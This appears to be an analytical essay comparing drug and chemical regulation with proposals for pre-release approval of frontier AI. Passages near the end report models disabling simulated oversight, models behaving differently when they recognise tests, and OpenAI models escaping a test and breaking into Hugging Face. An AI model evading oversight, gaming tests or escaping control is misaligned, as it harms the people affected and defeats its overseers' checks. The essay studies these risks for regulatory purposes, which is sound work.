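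Some surrogates have predicted patients' outcomes well, but others have failed badly. The FDA approved the leukaemia drug imatinib in 2001 because it restored patients' blood counts, and deaths from the disease later fell so sharply that the drop is visible in national statistics. By contrast, doctors used to give heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats often came before sudden death. When researchers ran a randomised trial, published in 1991, patients on two of these drugs died at more than twice the rate of patients on a placebo.

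An early approval based on a surrogate is easier to defend if better evidence arrives later, but that evidence often doesn't arrive. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies.

Most safety tests of AI models, such as written questions about virology, measure surrogates too, although this comparison is an inference.

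### One pivotal trial or two

The 1962 law speaks of "investigations" in the plural, and for decades the FDA generally took this to mean at least two successful trials. There is a simple statistical argument for that. By convention, a trial counts as a success only if a drug with no effect would produce such a good result at most 2.5% of the time. If two trials are independent, the chance that a useless drug passes both is

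0.025 × 0.025 = 0.000625, or 1 in 1,600.

One trial would let through 250 useless drugs in every 10,000, and two would let through about 6.

The trials' independence matters because a second trial protects against chance results but not against a flaw that both trials share, such as an outdated comparison treatment or a surrogate endpoint that doesn't predict the outcome it stands in for.

The 2.5% is the chance that a useless drug passes a trial. The share of passing drugs that are useless can be much higher, because it also depends on how many of the tested drugs work. Suppose companies test 1,000 drugs, 100 of them work, and a trial detects a working drug 90% of the time. One trial each would pass 90 working drugs and about 22 useless ones, so about a fifth of the drugs that passed would be useless. A second trial would cut the expected number of useless drugs to less than one, but it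 would also reject nine more working drugs. If 500 of the 1,000 drugs worked, only about 3% of those that passed a single trial would be useless.

In 1997 Congress explicitly authorized the FDA to accept one trial together with "confirmatory evidence", and the agency has used this authority widely for cancer drugs. In February 2026 the agency made this the default. Prasad and Makary (2026) announced the change in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, when Makary was the agency's commissioner and Prasad ran its centre for vaccines and other biological products. They argued that two trials made sense when companies barely understood the substances they were testing, but that companies now usually know how a drug is supposed to act and can check whether it does so in the body. A pivotal trial can cost $30 million to $150 million, and Prasad and Makary would rather have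 reviewers examine one trial closely than two in less depth.

In the example above, they are betting that drugs now enter trials with better odds. That bet will be better for some drugs than for others, and they concede that the FDA may still want a second trial if the drug's mechanism is vague, the outcome is short-term or a surrogate, or the first trial had a defect.

The draft guidance of June 2026 stated the policy more formally. Latham & Watkins' *FDA Revises Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that a company relying on one trial will generally need either a "highly persuasive" trial or "strong" confirmatory evidence. Confirmatory evidence might come from animal models, related diseases or other drugs of the same class. The new draft drops the 2019 draft's statement that two trials would be more convincing than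 one. The firm thinks the new draft mostly describes what the agency was already doing. It also notes that Makary and Prasad have left their posts.

The 2.5% threshold has also become more flexible. FDA may accept a weaker result if a disease is severe, rare or without good treatments, because delay would then do patients more harm. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), FDA also warns in the draft that the usual threshold may be too lenient for a drug that was unlikely to work. This fits the calculation above, in which long odds produced many false successes.

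Al-Faruque (2026), in *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*, reports that former senior FDA officials disliked how the agency developed and announced the policy. BioSpace's *FDA's One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* raises a more substantial worry, that even one large, well-run trial may not reveal all the benefits and risks of a drug for diabetes or high cholesterol, which affect huge numbers of people.

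### What a clean result can rule out

The worry about common diseases has a mathematical basis. If a company gives a drug to 3,000 people and none of them suffers liver failure, the true rate might be zero, or it might be low enough that these 3,000 people were lucky.

If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no cases among n people is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, statisticians set this chance at 5%:

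(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n, which is known as the "rule of three". With 3,000 people and no cases, one can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000.

For a drug with a million users, that bound would still allow up to 1,000 cases of liver failure, which is one reason the FDA keeps collecting reports after approval. The bound also matters for the one-trial policy, because when a trial finds no cases, halving the number of people tested doubles the bound. According to the draft guidance, a company may still need a larger trial, or another one, to learn enough about safety.

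The same arithmetic applies to AI, though this is an inference. A developer that runs 3,000 tests of some dangerous behaviour and sees none has shown, at best, that the behaviour occurs less than about once in 1,000 attempts. If the model then handles 100 million requests of the same kind a day, that bound would still allow 100,000 failures a day. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take 3 million clean tests, and lowering it to one in a billion would take 3 billion.

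AI developers have an advantage over drug companies because they can run millions of short automated tests without endangering anybody. But someone or something has to judge the results reliably, and a test in which an agent works for hours costs far more than a single question. The rule also assumes that the tests are a fair sample of real use, whereas attackers look for requests that work and then repeat them. And if a model can tell that it is being tested, as some can, even a billion clean results may reveal little about how it behaves elsewhere. No feasible number of clean tests is enough by itself when a failure could be catastrophic the first time it happens.

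### A randomised trial of an AI hazard

Researchers have shown that a randomised trial of an AI hazard is possible. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Participants attempted laboratory tasks related to work with viruses. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group, a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. A pooled analysis estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times.

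The trial is better evidence than a written test because people had to do the work. It also illustrates how a written test may mislead as a surrogate, since models had already beaten most experts on written virology questions. But the percentages represent only about four people in one group and five in the other. The range includes both no help and more than a doubling, so the trial can't show whether the models were dangerous.

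Using drug-style trials to test AI systems for danger would create an incentive problem. A drug company has to find a difference between its drug and a placebo, so it has a reason to run a trial large enough to detect one. An AI developer would prefer to find no difference, and the easiest way to do that is to run a small trial.

In 2008 the FDA told makers of new diabetes drugs that before approval they had to show, with 95% confidence, that any increase in heart attacks and similar events was below 80%. Finding no significant increase wasn't enough. An AI regulator could similarly set a maximum acceptable increase in a novice's chance of success and require the developer to rule out anything larger. The biology trial would have failed an 80% limit because its range extends to an increase of 162%. This extension of the diabetes rule to AI is an inference.

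### Proposals for an "FDA for AI"

The lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed an "FDA for algorithms" in 2016, six years before ChatGPT was released, arguing that complex drugs and opaque algorithms are hard to understand in similar ways. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable AI systems and that models should have to pass tests before deployment.

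In October 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said in a podcast interview that AI companies should have to convince a regulator that their products are safe before releasing them (Shibu, *The 'Godfather of AI' Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process*, 2026). According to 凤凰网's *"AI教父"辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), he put the cost of satisfying the FDA at roughly a billion dollars and thought AI companies should face at least that kind of requirement. He guessed that only a year or two remained before the situation became much worse. According to 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), he had just attended a closed briefing for US senators, where the idea of proving safety before release came up.

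Hinton's proposal is mainly about the burden of proof. Today a company can release a model, watch what happens and fix problems afterwards, and he wants proof before release. He gives much less detail about what would count as proof.

Salvador offers the most detailed scheme, based mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies new types of aircraft. A company would need permission before training any model with more than a set amount of computing power. It would describe the model, forecast how the model's abilities will develop and agree to security measures. During training, the regulator would list requirements for that model, and the company would plan an experiment to show that the model meets each one. After training, the company would run the experiments and the regulator would check them. If the model passed, the company would receive a document stating the conditions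 under which it may deploy the model.

Regulation that starts before training has a clear advantage over a rule that applies only at release. A rejected drug goes unused and harms nobody, but a thief can copy an unreleased model, and its developer can use it internally. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, so a regulator that reviewed only products ready for release might not have learned of the break-in until it was over.

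AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) focuses mainly on how much evidence the FDA's power to keep drugs off the market has produced, and takes no position on whether the United States needs a new agency. It cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski's observation that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. Large technology companies can treat fines as a cost of doing business, but a company that can't enter the market earns nothing from its product. Carpenter and Ezell add that drug companies want to stay on good terms with the FDA because they will need its approval for their next drug.

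AI Now Institute also wants developers to show what their products are good for. If there is always some risk, a regulator has to compare it with the benefits, and there is often little solid evidence of those either. Congress began requiring evidence of benefit for drugs in 1962, but most proposals for AI leave this requirement out. It is easiest to apply to a product with one purpose, such as software that reads X-rays. For a general-purpose model, nobody can list all the uses or possible harms in advance. AI Now Institute therefore thinks FDA-style approval suits applications better than the models underneath them. For the models, it suggests looking at how financial regulators handle risks to the whole financial system.

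Opponents say that approval would protect the largest companies. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that big firms can afford lawyers and survive long delays, while start-ups, university laboratories and open-source developers can't. The AI Now Institute agrees that the FDA's hurdles have reduced competition among drug companies. The same opponents also object on constitutional grounds that requiring approval for software that produces speech could amount to censorship in advance. A high threshold for computing power would spare most small developers, at least while training a frontier model remains expensive, but it would not answer the constitutional objection.

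### Where frontier AI doesn't fit

Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Ezell ask what has to be true of an industry before approval can work. They define approval regulation as a system in which a company must test its product and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead. It depends on conditions that drugs mostly meet and frontier AI mostly didn't in 2024:

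| Condition | Drugs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A clearly defined product | A molecule, the same for every patient | A model that developers and users can modify after testing |
| Identifiable companies | One company submits the application and answers for it | The main developers are known, but many other firms adapt and deploy their models |
| Measurable risks | Familiar harms, such as liver damage, with known ways to count them | Harms that nobody may have thought of, and no established warning signs of catastrophe |
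| Visible testing | Registered trials, with hospitals and outside scientists involved | Tests mostly inside the company, which chooses what to share |
| Visible development and sale | Doctors, pharmacies and insurers make secret sales difficult | Large training runs may be detectable, but copied, foreign or cheaply trained models are harder to find |

Trial evidence is also less reliable when the product changes. The FDA can pool results from thousands of patients because they all took the same molecule. If one company retrains an AI model on new data and another connects it to software tools, a test of the original model may not apply to either version.

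Carpenter and Ezell consider two of the obstacles the most serious. One is enforcement, meaning whether a regulator could make companies test rigorously and stop them from developing or deploying models without permission. There has been some progress, since SB 53 gives California information about the industry that no American regulator had in 2024. But AI companies are still overseen far less closely than banks, which Carpenter and Ezell use as a comparison. American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022.

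The other obstacle is that drug approval relies on large samples and well-defined risks. Regulators know that a new drug may damage the liver, how to detect the damage and roughly what it leads to. With frontier AI, they may be able to identify a possible harm but not estimate its probability, and there may be harms that nobody has identified. One common way to look for harms is red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Carpenter and Ezell compare it to the stress tests that regulators ran on financial institutions before the 2008 crisis, which failed because none included a severe enough fall in house prices.

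Salvador supports approval but identifies much the same weakness. Two of the five main challenges in *Certified Safe* are writing a complete list of safety requirements and finding reliable experiments for each one. Until somebody solves those problems, the outcome of almost every case would depend on who bore the burden of proof. A strict regulator would have to refuse every frontier model, because no developer could prove its model safe. A lenient one would approve models on weak evidence, and the public might trust the approval more than it deserved.

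Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of requiring approval for AI. The FDA's system took most of a century to develop, and the agency learned to judge trials while statisticians and doctors were learning to run them. They suggest that AI regulators could learn in the same way from lighter rules, such as registration and incident reports. They also see a danger in going slowly. Congress could learn from the sulfanilamide deaths because the damage was limited, but the worst AI scenarios might leave no such opportunity.

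### How the FDA treats AI

The FDA already regulates AI in medical devices, but it doesn't hold most of it to the standard for drugs. The highest-risk devices need full approval. Most AI devices reach the market through clearance, for which the manufacturer must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. This means the new device has the same purpose and any differences in technology raise no new kinds of safety question. The older device may have been cleared by comparison with a still older one, and the FDA often requires no clinical trial at any point.

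In August 2026, Abulibdeh and colleagues could link only 34 of 1,357 cleared AI devices (2.5%) to a prospective trial, which enrols patients first and then follows what happens to them. Most of the rest presumably relied on stored data, such as old scans for which the diagnosis was already known. Accuracy on old scans is another surrogate, because software that can find a tumour in a scan may not improve patients' health when doctors use it.

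The lighter rule is defensible because many of these devices only mark an image for a radiologist, who still makes the diagnosis, and because a trial for every small variation on an existing product would be expensive and add little. But medical software has a defined purpose, a known manufacturer and measurable outcomes, so it meets Carpenter and Ezell's conditions far better than a frontier model does. If drug-style trials are rare even for medical software, an "FDA for AI" that copied the FDA's current treatment of AI would require much less proof than Hinton has in mind.

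## Weighing all the evidence, including mechanism

Drug regulators can ask for a randomised trial because a new drug might help the people who take it, but nobody can ethically run such a trial of a suspected poison. Food and chemical regulators therefore combine weaker kinds of evidence, such as cancer rates among factory workers, tumours in rats and damage to cells in a dish. They call this "weight of evidence", a structured judgement in which no single kind of study is decisive. An AI regulator would be in a similar position, with test results, a few incidents and experts who disagree, though this is an inference.

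### EFSA's three steps

*Guidance on the use of the weight of evidence approach* (Hardy, Benford and colleagues, 2017) sets out how to weigh evidence in all of EFSA's scientific assessments.

First, the assessors assemble the evidence. They settle on a precise question, search for anything that might help answer it, and group what they find by type into "lines of evidence". Some lines are standalone and offer an answer by themselves, while others are complementary and answer the question only in combination. For example, to estimate the risk from a substance, an assessor needs to know both how toxic it is and how much of it people eat.

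Next, they weigh each line of evidence for reliability and relevance. Reliability is how correct the information is. Relevance is how much it would help answer the question if it were fully correct. A well-run study of rats may be highly reliable but only partly relevant to people, and repeating it more carefully would not make it more relevant.

Finally, they combine the lines of evidence into a conclusion. They check whether the lines agree and, where they don't, whether differences in reliability or relevance explain why. They also have to notice when lines depend on each other. If three friends say a mushroom is edible but all relied on the same field guide, their agreement is little more evidence than one friend's opinion.

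The conclusion should give the range of possible answers and, where assessors can estimate it, the probability of each. If they can't quantify the probabilities at all, each could be anywhere between 0% and 100%, and Hardy and colleagues tell them to consider whether the evidence supports any conclusion. Assessors should also list the studies they would have liked to have, since a missing line of evidence adds no weight. To see how much the conclusion depends on one line of evidence, they can reassess the evidence without it.

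The guidance doesn't prescribe how to weigh the evidence. Some panels discuss it until they agree, some use a rating scheme such as GRADE, and some build a statistical model. In risk assessments of chemicals in food, assessors often consider all the evidence and then rely only on the study that leads to the most protective result.

### How IARC reaches its groups

IARC has stricter rules for combining evidence. Its experts separately grade the evidence from humans, from animals and on mechanism, meaning how the agent would cause cancer.

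Human evidence is "sufficient" when IARC's experts can rule out chance, bias and confounding with reasonable confidence. Confounding is the influence of some other factor, such as heavy smoking among exposed workers. Human evidence is "limited" when a causal explanation is credible but the experts can't rule out chance, bias or confounding with reasonable confidence, and "inadequate" when studies are missing, poor or contradictory. Animal evidence is usually sufficient when the agent causes malignant tumours in two species, or in two independent studies of one species.

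For mechanism, the experts look for ten characteristics that known human carcinogens tend to have, including damaging DNA, causing chronic inflammation and suppressing the immune system. They call this evidence strong when several different experimental systems give consistent results. The grades then lead to a group:

| Evidence | Usual group |
|---|---|
| Sufficient evidence in humans | 1, carcinogenic |
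| Sufficient evidence in animals, plus strong evidence of mechanism in exposed people | 1, carcinogenic |
| Two of these: limited evidence in humans, sufficient evidence in animals, strong evidence of mechanism. At least one must involve people or human cells. | 2A, probably carcinogenic |
| Only one of those three | 2B, possibly carcinogenic |
| Anything else | 3, not classifiable |

An agent in IARC's Group 3 isn't necessarily safe, and often nobody has done the research. Evidence of safety is hard to get because some cancers take more than 20 years to appear. IARC holds that a study that follows people for much less than about 30 years after exposure can't show that an agent doesn't cause cancer.

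Ethylene oxide, a gas that hospitals and factories use to sterilise medical equipment, is in Group 1 because of its mechanism. IARC found only limited evidence in humans, mainly for breast cancer and cancers of the lymphatic system, and sufficient evidence in animals. Those two grades alone would have put the gas in Group 2A. But it reacts directly with DNA, and workers with more exposure had more chromosome damage in their blood cells. In mice, all 23 lung tumours that followed exposure had mutations in the cancer gene K-Ras, compared with 27 of 108 spontaneous tumours. IARC relied heavily on the evidence of mechanism in its overall verdict, and it had already reached the same verdict in *Ethylene Oxide* (1994).

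Some studies of workers with low exposure, around one part per million or less, found no extra chromosome damage. The mechanism is therefore stronger evidence that ethylene oxide can cause cancer than it is for any estimate of how much cancer low doses cause.

Evidence about mechanism can also lower a substance's classification. Saccharin causes bladder tumours in rats through crystals that form in their urine but not in human urine, so IARC moved it from Group 2B to Group 3 in 1999. Mechanistic evidence will probably matter more in future, because researchers are running fewer conventional cancer studies in animals, according to IARC's *Report of the Advisory Group to Recommend an Update to the Preamble* (2019).

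### When a known mechanism misleads

The standard warning against relying on mechanism is the case of encainide and flecainide, two heart drugs that raised deaths among heart attack survivors. Doctors had expected the drugs to prevent deaths because they suppressed irregular heartbeats.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this. The researchers first tried the drugs on each patient and kept only the patients whose irregular beats decreased. They then randomly assigned these patients to continue on a drug or receive a placebo. Over an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the two drugs died (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%). The drugs were supposed to prevent deaths from disturbed heart rhythm, but 43 patients on the drugs died this way, compared with 16 on placebo.

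The doctors were right that the drugs suppressed irregular beats, but the drugs could also trigger fatal rhythms. Evidence of mechanism covers one path from cause to outcome, while a trial measures the combined effect of all the paths, including those nobody has thought of.

IARC uses mechanism more safely than the heart doctors did, because it considers mechanism alongside evidence of cancer, not in place of it. Ethylene oxide reached Group 1 only because animals exposed to it had also developed cancer. An AI developer that trains a model until it stops misbehaving in tests is closer to the heart doctors, though this comparison is an inference. The training has suppressed the visible sign of danger, but the developer needs separate evidence that it has reduced the danger itself.

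### The Russo–Williamson thesis

The philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences* (2007) that establishing a cause normally takes two kinds of evidence. One is statistical and shows that the effect is more common when the cause is present. The other shows that a mechanism connects them.

Mechanistic and statistical evidence each make up for a weakness in the other. CAST shows how relying on mechanism alone can go wrong. A trial that Leonard Leibovici published in 2001 shows the problem with relying on statistics alone. Someone prayed for a randomly chosen half of 3,393 hospital patients, between four and ten years after they had been ill, and the patients in the prayer group had left hospital sooner. Almost nobody concluded that the prayers had worked backwards in time, because no known mechanism could do that and chance was a better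 explanation.

Critics point to discoveries that came before any mechanism was known. John Snow linked cholera to dirty water in the 1850s, decades before most doctors accepted that a bacterium caused it. Defenders answer that the thesis requires only evidence that some mechanism exists, not evidence of its details. But a very good set of trials is itself evidence of this, so on this reading the thesis may add little to a demand for good statistics.

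IARC takes a middle position. It cites a handbook on evaluating mechanisms that Russo and Williamson helped to write, but it does not require evidence of mechanism when the human evidence is sufficient. Russo and Williamson's thesis is most useful where the statistical evidence is weak, and that evidence is very weak for severe AI harms. The thesis is also about when people can claim to have established a cause, and a regulator may have good reason to act before then.

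### Why agencies disagree about glyphosate

Careful panels can follow these methods and still reach opposite conclusions. In March 2015 IARC put glyphosate, the world's most widely used weedkiller, in Group 2A. It found limited evidence in humans (for non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a blood cancer), sufficient evidence in animals and strong evidence of mechanism. That November EFSA concluded that glyphosate was "unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard to humans". ECHA and the EPA also declined to call it a carcinogen.

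People often explain the split by saying that IARC judges hazard while regulators judge risk. This can't be the whole explanation, since EFSA's conclusion was about hazard too. The agencies also differed over what to count:

- IARC used only publicly available studies, while EFSA and the EPA also used unpublished studies from manufacturers. Charles Benbrook, who has been a paid expert for people suing the main manufacturer, compared the evidence on genetic damage in 2019. Of the company studies that the EPA relied on, 99% found no damage, while 70% of the published studies that IARC relied on found some.
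- IARC considered the weedkillers that people spray, which contain other ingredients, as well as pure glyphosate. EFSA assessed glyphosate alone.
- Some groups of exposed rodents had more tumours than the untreated animals in the same experiment, but no more than untreated animals in some earlier ones. EFSA gave such results little weight. IARC's current rules say that it is generally inappropriate to dismiss them for that reason.

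Later evidence did not settle the dispute. A 2018 study of 54,251 American pesticide applicators found no overall link between glyphosate and cancer. In 2022 a federal appeals court threw out the EPA's cancer finding, partly because the agency had described glyphosate as "not likely" to cause cancer even though it had said it could not reach a conclusion about non-Hodgkin lymphoma.

An AI assessor would face the first two choices as well, though this is again an inference. The assessor would have to decide how far to trust developers' unpublished tests, and whether to judge the bare model or the product people use, with its tools and filters. It would be better to make both choices before the results come in, when nobody knows which side each choice will favour.

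### Acting without complete data

Regulators often have to set a limit when important data are missing. The EPA fills many of the gaps with default assumptions, which it uses unless it has good evidence for something else.

For most harms other than cancer, the EPA starts with a dose that caused no visible harm in animals. It typically divides that dose by 10 in case people are more sensitive than animals, and by another 10 because some people are more sensitive than others. If the starting dose was 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day in rats, the limit for people would be 0.1. The EPA may divide further if the studies were short or incomplete.

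If the agency doesn't know how a substance causes cancer, it normally assumes that the risk falls in a straight line to zero as the dose falls to zero, so no dose is completely safe. Suppose 10 milligrams a day gives an extra 10% of rats cancer. On that assumption, the extra risk is one in a million at 0.0001 milligrams a day. Nobody could check this directly, because by the rule of three it would take about 3 million rats without any extra tumours to show that the risk was below one in a million.

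Defaults also affect the burden of proof. When data are missing, the cautious assumption stands, so a company that wants a looser limit has a reason to produce the data.

In 1973 the EPA ordered refiners to cut the lead in petrol over five years, and the courts had to decide how far the agency could go without proof. The Clean Air Act allowed such an order if emissions from an additive "will endanger" public health. Lead was known to be poisonous at high levels, and cars produced about 90% of the lead in the air. But people also absorbed lead from food and old paint, and nobody could separate the effects of the different sources.

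Ethyl Corporation and other companies argued that the law required proof of actual harm. The D.C. Circuit Court of Appeals rejected this argument by five votes to four in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976). Judge J. Skelly Wright wrote that a hurricane can endanger a town and then miss it. He treated danger as a combination of probability and severity, so a smaller chance of a greater harm could justify action. He also warned that certainty about environmental harm may come only after the harm has occurred.

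Wright based the ruling on the wording of the law. Another section of the same Act allowed the EPA to list a pollutant only if it had an "adverse effect", and he thought that phrase did require actual harm. The EPA had also found a "significant" risk from lead in petrol, the finding OSHA lacked when it lost the benzene case in 1980.

Later evidence supported the EPA. Average blood lead in Americans fell by about 37% between 1976 and 1980, while refiners were using less lead. However, McGarity (2019) recounts in *MTBE* that the industry's preferred replacement, MTBE, had leaked from tens of thousands of underground tanks and polluted groundwater by the end of the 1990s.

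I infer from Wright's reasoning that a regulator could act on a lower probability of losing control of AI than of an increase in fraud. But that reasoning offers no guidance when nobody can estimate the probability.

### The 2025 science order

In May 2025 President Donald Trump signed *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, an order that requires federal agencies to use a "weight of scientific evidence" approach. The order defines this approach much as EFSA does. Agencies must consider the quality and relevance of each piece of information and then combine the pieces transparently. The order is more distinctive on defaults, because it says agencies should rely on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary assumptions" only where the law requires it or where they are "otherwise pertinent", an exception that leaves agencies a lot of discretion. The order also requires agencies to review what they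 did under the previous administration.

EPA's *Implementation of Gold Standard Science* (2026) reports that the agency has proposed adding the order's definition to its rules for evaluating chemicals already on the market. The proposal would also let the EPA choose which uses and exposures to examine, and take workers' protective equipment into account.

In April 2026, the agency's deputy administrator made a larger change in *Future Development and Use of Risk Assessments* (Fotouhi, 2026). He moved the job of judging hazards and doses from a central programme, the Integrated Risk Information System (IRIS), to the offices that write regulations, and told those offices to review past decisions that had used IRIS figures.

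Fotouhi's main scientific complaint is that IRIS stacked cautious assumptions. The complaint has some merit. Suppose only 1 substance in 20 needs the full tenfold allowance for differences between animals and people, and only 1 in 20 needs the full allowance for differences among people. If the two are unrelated, only 1 in 400 needs both.

His example is ethylene oxide. Critics say that the IRIS figure is at least 10,000 times lower than the levels that occur naturally in the body. But a natural level doesn't show that adding more is harmless, just as the lead in everybody's blood in 1973 didn't show that more lead was harmless. The EPA's own reassessment is much more modest, finding that two statistical choices made the figure up to five times too strict. Neither choice involved extrapolating from rats, because the EPA had calculated the figure from cancers among workers. The Union of Concerned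 Scientists' *EPA Leadership Strip the Agency of Its Ability to Protect Us* replies that a recent draft assessment by California reached the same conclusions as IRIS.

The EPA has also changed how it treats uncertain benefits. Its 2024 proposal to limit pollution from power plant turbines valued the long-term health benefits at up to $670 million. E&E News' *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule* reports that the final rule gave no estimate, because the agency thought its usual method gave a "false sense of precision". Under EFSA's guidance, the agency would report a wider range instead. Without a figure, readers may assume the benefit is zero.

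The agency's best-known recent decision is weaker evidence of a new scientific standard. In 2026 it repealed its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" the public (quoted in Mondaq's *Trump's EPA Abandons Climate Action*). Congress had adopted that wording in 1977, after the Ethyl ruling. The draft repeal attacked climate science, but according to E&E News' *EPA yanks attacks on climate science from endangerment repeal*, the final version used only legal arguments.

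### A sample table for loss of control

Loss of control has no record of harm, so it is a good test of the weight-of-evidence method. Assessors might ask whether a frontier model working as an agent could irreversibly escape its developer's control. Bengio and colleagues list three conditions (capability, tendency and opportunity), and evidence about them is what EFSA calls complementary.

One line of evidence comes from studying model internals. Researchers look for patterns of activity inside a model that go with a particular idea, then strengthen or weaken those patterns and observe how the model's behaviour changes. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, it reported that weakening patterns linked to recognising tests made the model misbehave somewhat more often in some cases. IARC values similar experiments, in which researchers block a suspected step towards cancer and see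 whether fewer tumours develop.

The grades in the table are inferences, and another assessor could reasonably change some of them.

| Line of evidence | Example | Reliability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural tests | Models told to reach a goal "at all costs" switched off simulated oversight | Moderate. Others can repeat the tests, but some models can tell that they are in one. | Low to moderate. The instructions were artificial and the oversight was simulated. |
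| Study of model internals | Weakening a model's recognition of tests changed its behaviour | Low to moderate. Researchers may misread what a pattern represents. | Moderate. It concerns tendency, and how far to trust the tests. |
| Incidents | OpenAI's models escaped an internal test and broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 | High that it happened, lower on why | Moderate. The systems and the victim were real, but the loss of control was not irreversible. |
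| Expert judgement | Some experts think extinction is plausible, while others think loss of control is implausible | Low. They disagree widely and have no past cases to learn from. | High. It addresses the whole question. |

These lines of evidence are not independent. The experts have read about the tests and the incident, so giving their opinions full weight would count some of the evidence twice. The work on internals also suggests that a clean test result may make the system look safer than it is.

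The overall assessment would change little without expert judgement but a lot without the Hugging Face incident, because the remaining direct evidence comes from artificial settings. No line of evidence shows whether a model could hold out against a determined effort to shut it down. This is a serious gap, and more evidence about models' tendencies can't fill it, because the missing evidence is about capability.

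Good evidence supports the conclusion that some models will undermine oversight under some conditions. The probability of an irreversible loss of control remains so uncertain that an assessor following EFSA's guidance should give a very wide range or no figure.

### What an IARC-style grade would need

An assessor could imitate IARC by treating incidents in real use as the human evidence, behavioural tests as the animal evidence, and studies of a model's internals as the evidence on mechanism. The evidence from incidents would be inadequate and the evidence from internals limited, so the grade would depend on the behavioural tests.

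Models from several developers have behaved badly in tests, which is a little like finding tumours in several species. If that made the test evidence sufficient, loss of control would go into Group 2B, as a possible hazard. But a model that switches off simulated oversight has not escaped anyone's control. Its behaviour is more like a precancerous growth in an animal, which IARC treats only as supporting evidence. On that stricter reading, loss of control belongs in Group 3, because the evidence is too weak to classify it.

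A better grade would require confirmed cases to learn from. IARC took its ten characteristics from the human carcinogens it had already identified, and most of the ones adequately tested in animals caused cancer in at least one species. An irreversible loss of control over AI has never happened, so nobody can say which test results or internal patterns would come before one.

Researchers could start with lesser failures, such as cheating on a task or deceiving a user, which happen often enough to be counted. They could find out which warning signs accompany those failures in real use, and check their methods on models deliberately made flawed. The same signs might not apply to a much more severe failure, but they would be a better starting point than a made-up list.

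A grading panel would also need evidence it could inspect. IARC works from public studies, but outsiders can't examine the internals of a closed model unless its developer lets them. The panel would also need to know which version of a model each study tested.

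## Testing stand-ins when people cannot be exposed

A stand-in is an animal, small model or simulation that researchers test in place of the person or system of interest. AI researchers can try out a warning sign or a remedy on models they have deliberately made flawed. The results are useful only if those models resemble the ones people worry about. Drug regulators have the same difficulty with animals, and in 2002 the FDA set out when it would approve a drug because it had worked in animal tests.

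### Why the FDA made an exception

Drug makers ordinarily have to show in trials that a drug helps patients, but the maker of a nerve gas antidote can't. A trial would require poisoning healthy volunteers, and the maker can't wait for patients because gas attacks are rare and nobody knows where the next one will be.

The FDA's exception for such products is *New Drug and Biological Drug Products; Evidence Needed to Demonstrate Effectiveness* (2002), usually known as the Animal Rule. This regulation covers treatments for serious or life-threatening conditions caused by lethal or permanently disabling chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear substances. A company can use it only if deliberately exposing volunteers would be unethical, trials after an accident or attack haven't been feasible, and the FDA has no other way to approve the product.

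That last condition can rule out even a treatment for a biological weapon. In 2000 the FDA used human data to approve the antibiotic ciprofloxacin for people who had inhaled anthrax. Doctors already knew the drug cured other infections, and volunteers who took it had blood levels at least as high as those associated with survival in infected animals. The FDA could therefore treat the blood level as a surrogate endpoint.

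The FDA first planned to limit the rule to products that improved on existing treatments. It dropped this limit after the anthrax attacks of 2001, because some patients would be allergic to one drug and supplies of another might run short. It expected about one application every three years, but FDA's *Animal Rule Information* lists 19 approvals between 2003 and 2024, including products for plague, botulism, cyanide poisoning and radiation sickness.

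### The four criteria

Animal studies must establish that a product is "reasonably likely to produce clinical benefit in humans". The FDA accepts them as evidence of effectiveness only if they meet four criteria:

- Scientists understand reasonably well how the substance does harm and how the product prevents or reduces it.
- The product works in more than one species likely to respond as people would. A single species is enough if researchers know it well enough as a model of the disease to predict the human response.
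- The studies measure something clearly related to the benefit people want, generally survival or the prevention of severe illness.
- Data from animals and people allow the company to choose an effective human dose.

The FDA doesn't ask the makers of ordinary drugs to explain how their drugs work. As FDA officials pointed out, quinine and Edward Jenner's smallpox vaccine worked before doctors accepted that germs cause disease. A trial in patients shows directly that a drug helps people, whatever the reason. After a trial in monkeys, a shared mechanism is the main reason to expect the same result in people. But the company can't rely on mechanism alone and must also show that its drug keeps animals alive.

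One commenter on the draft rule argued that good independent studies in a single species should be enough. The FDA disagreed because, in EFSA's terms, repeating a study in monkeys makes the result more reliable but no more relevant to people. Many treatments have worked in animals and then failed in patients.

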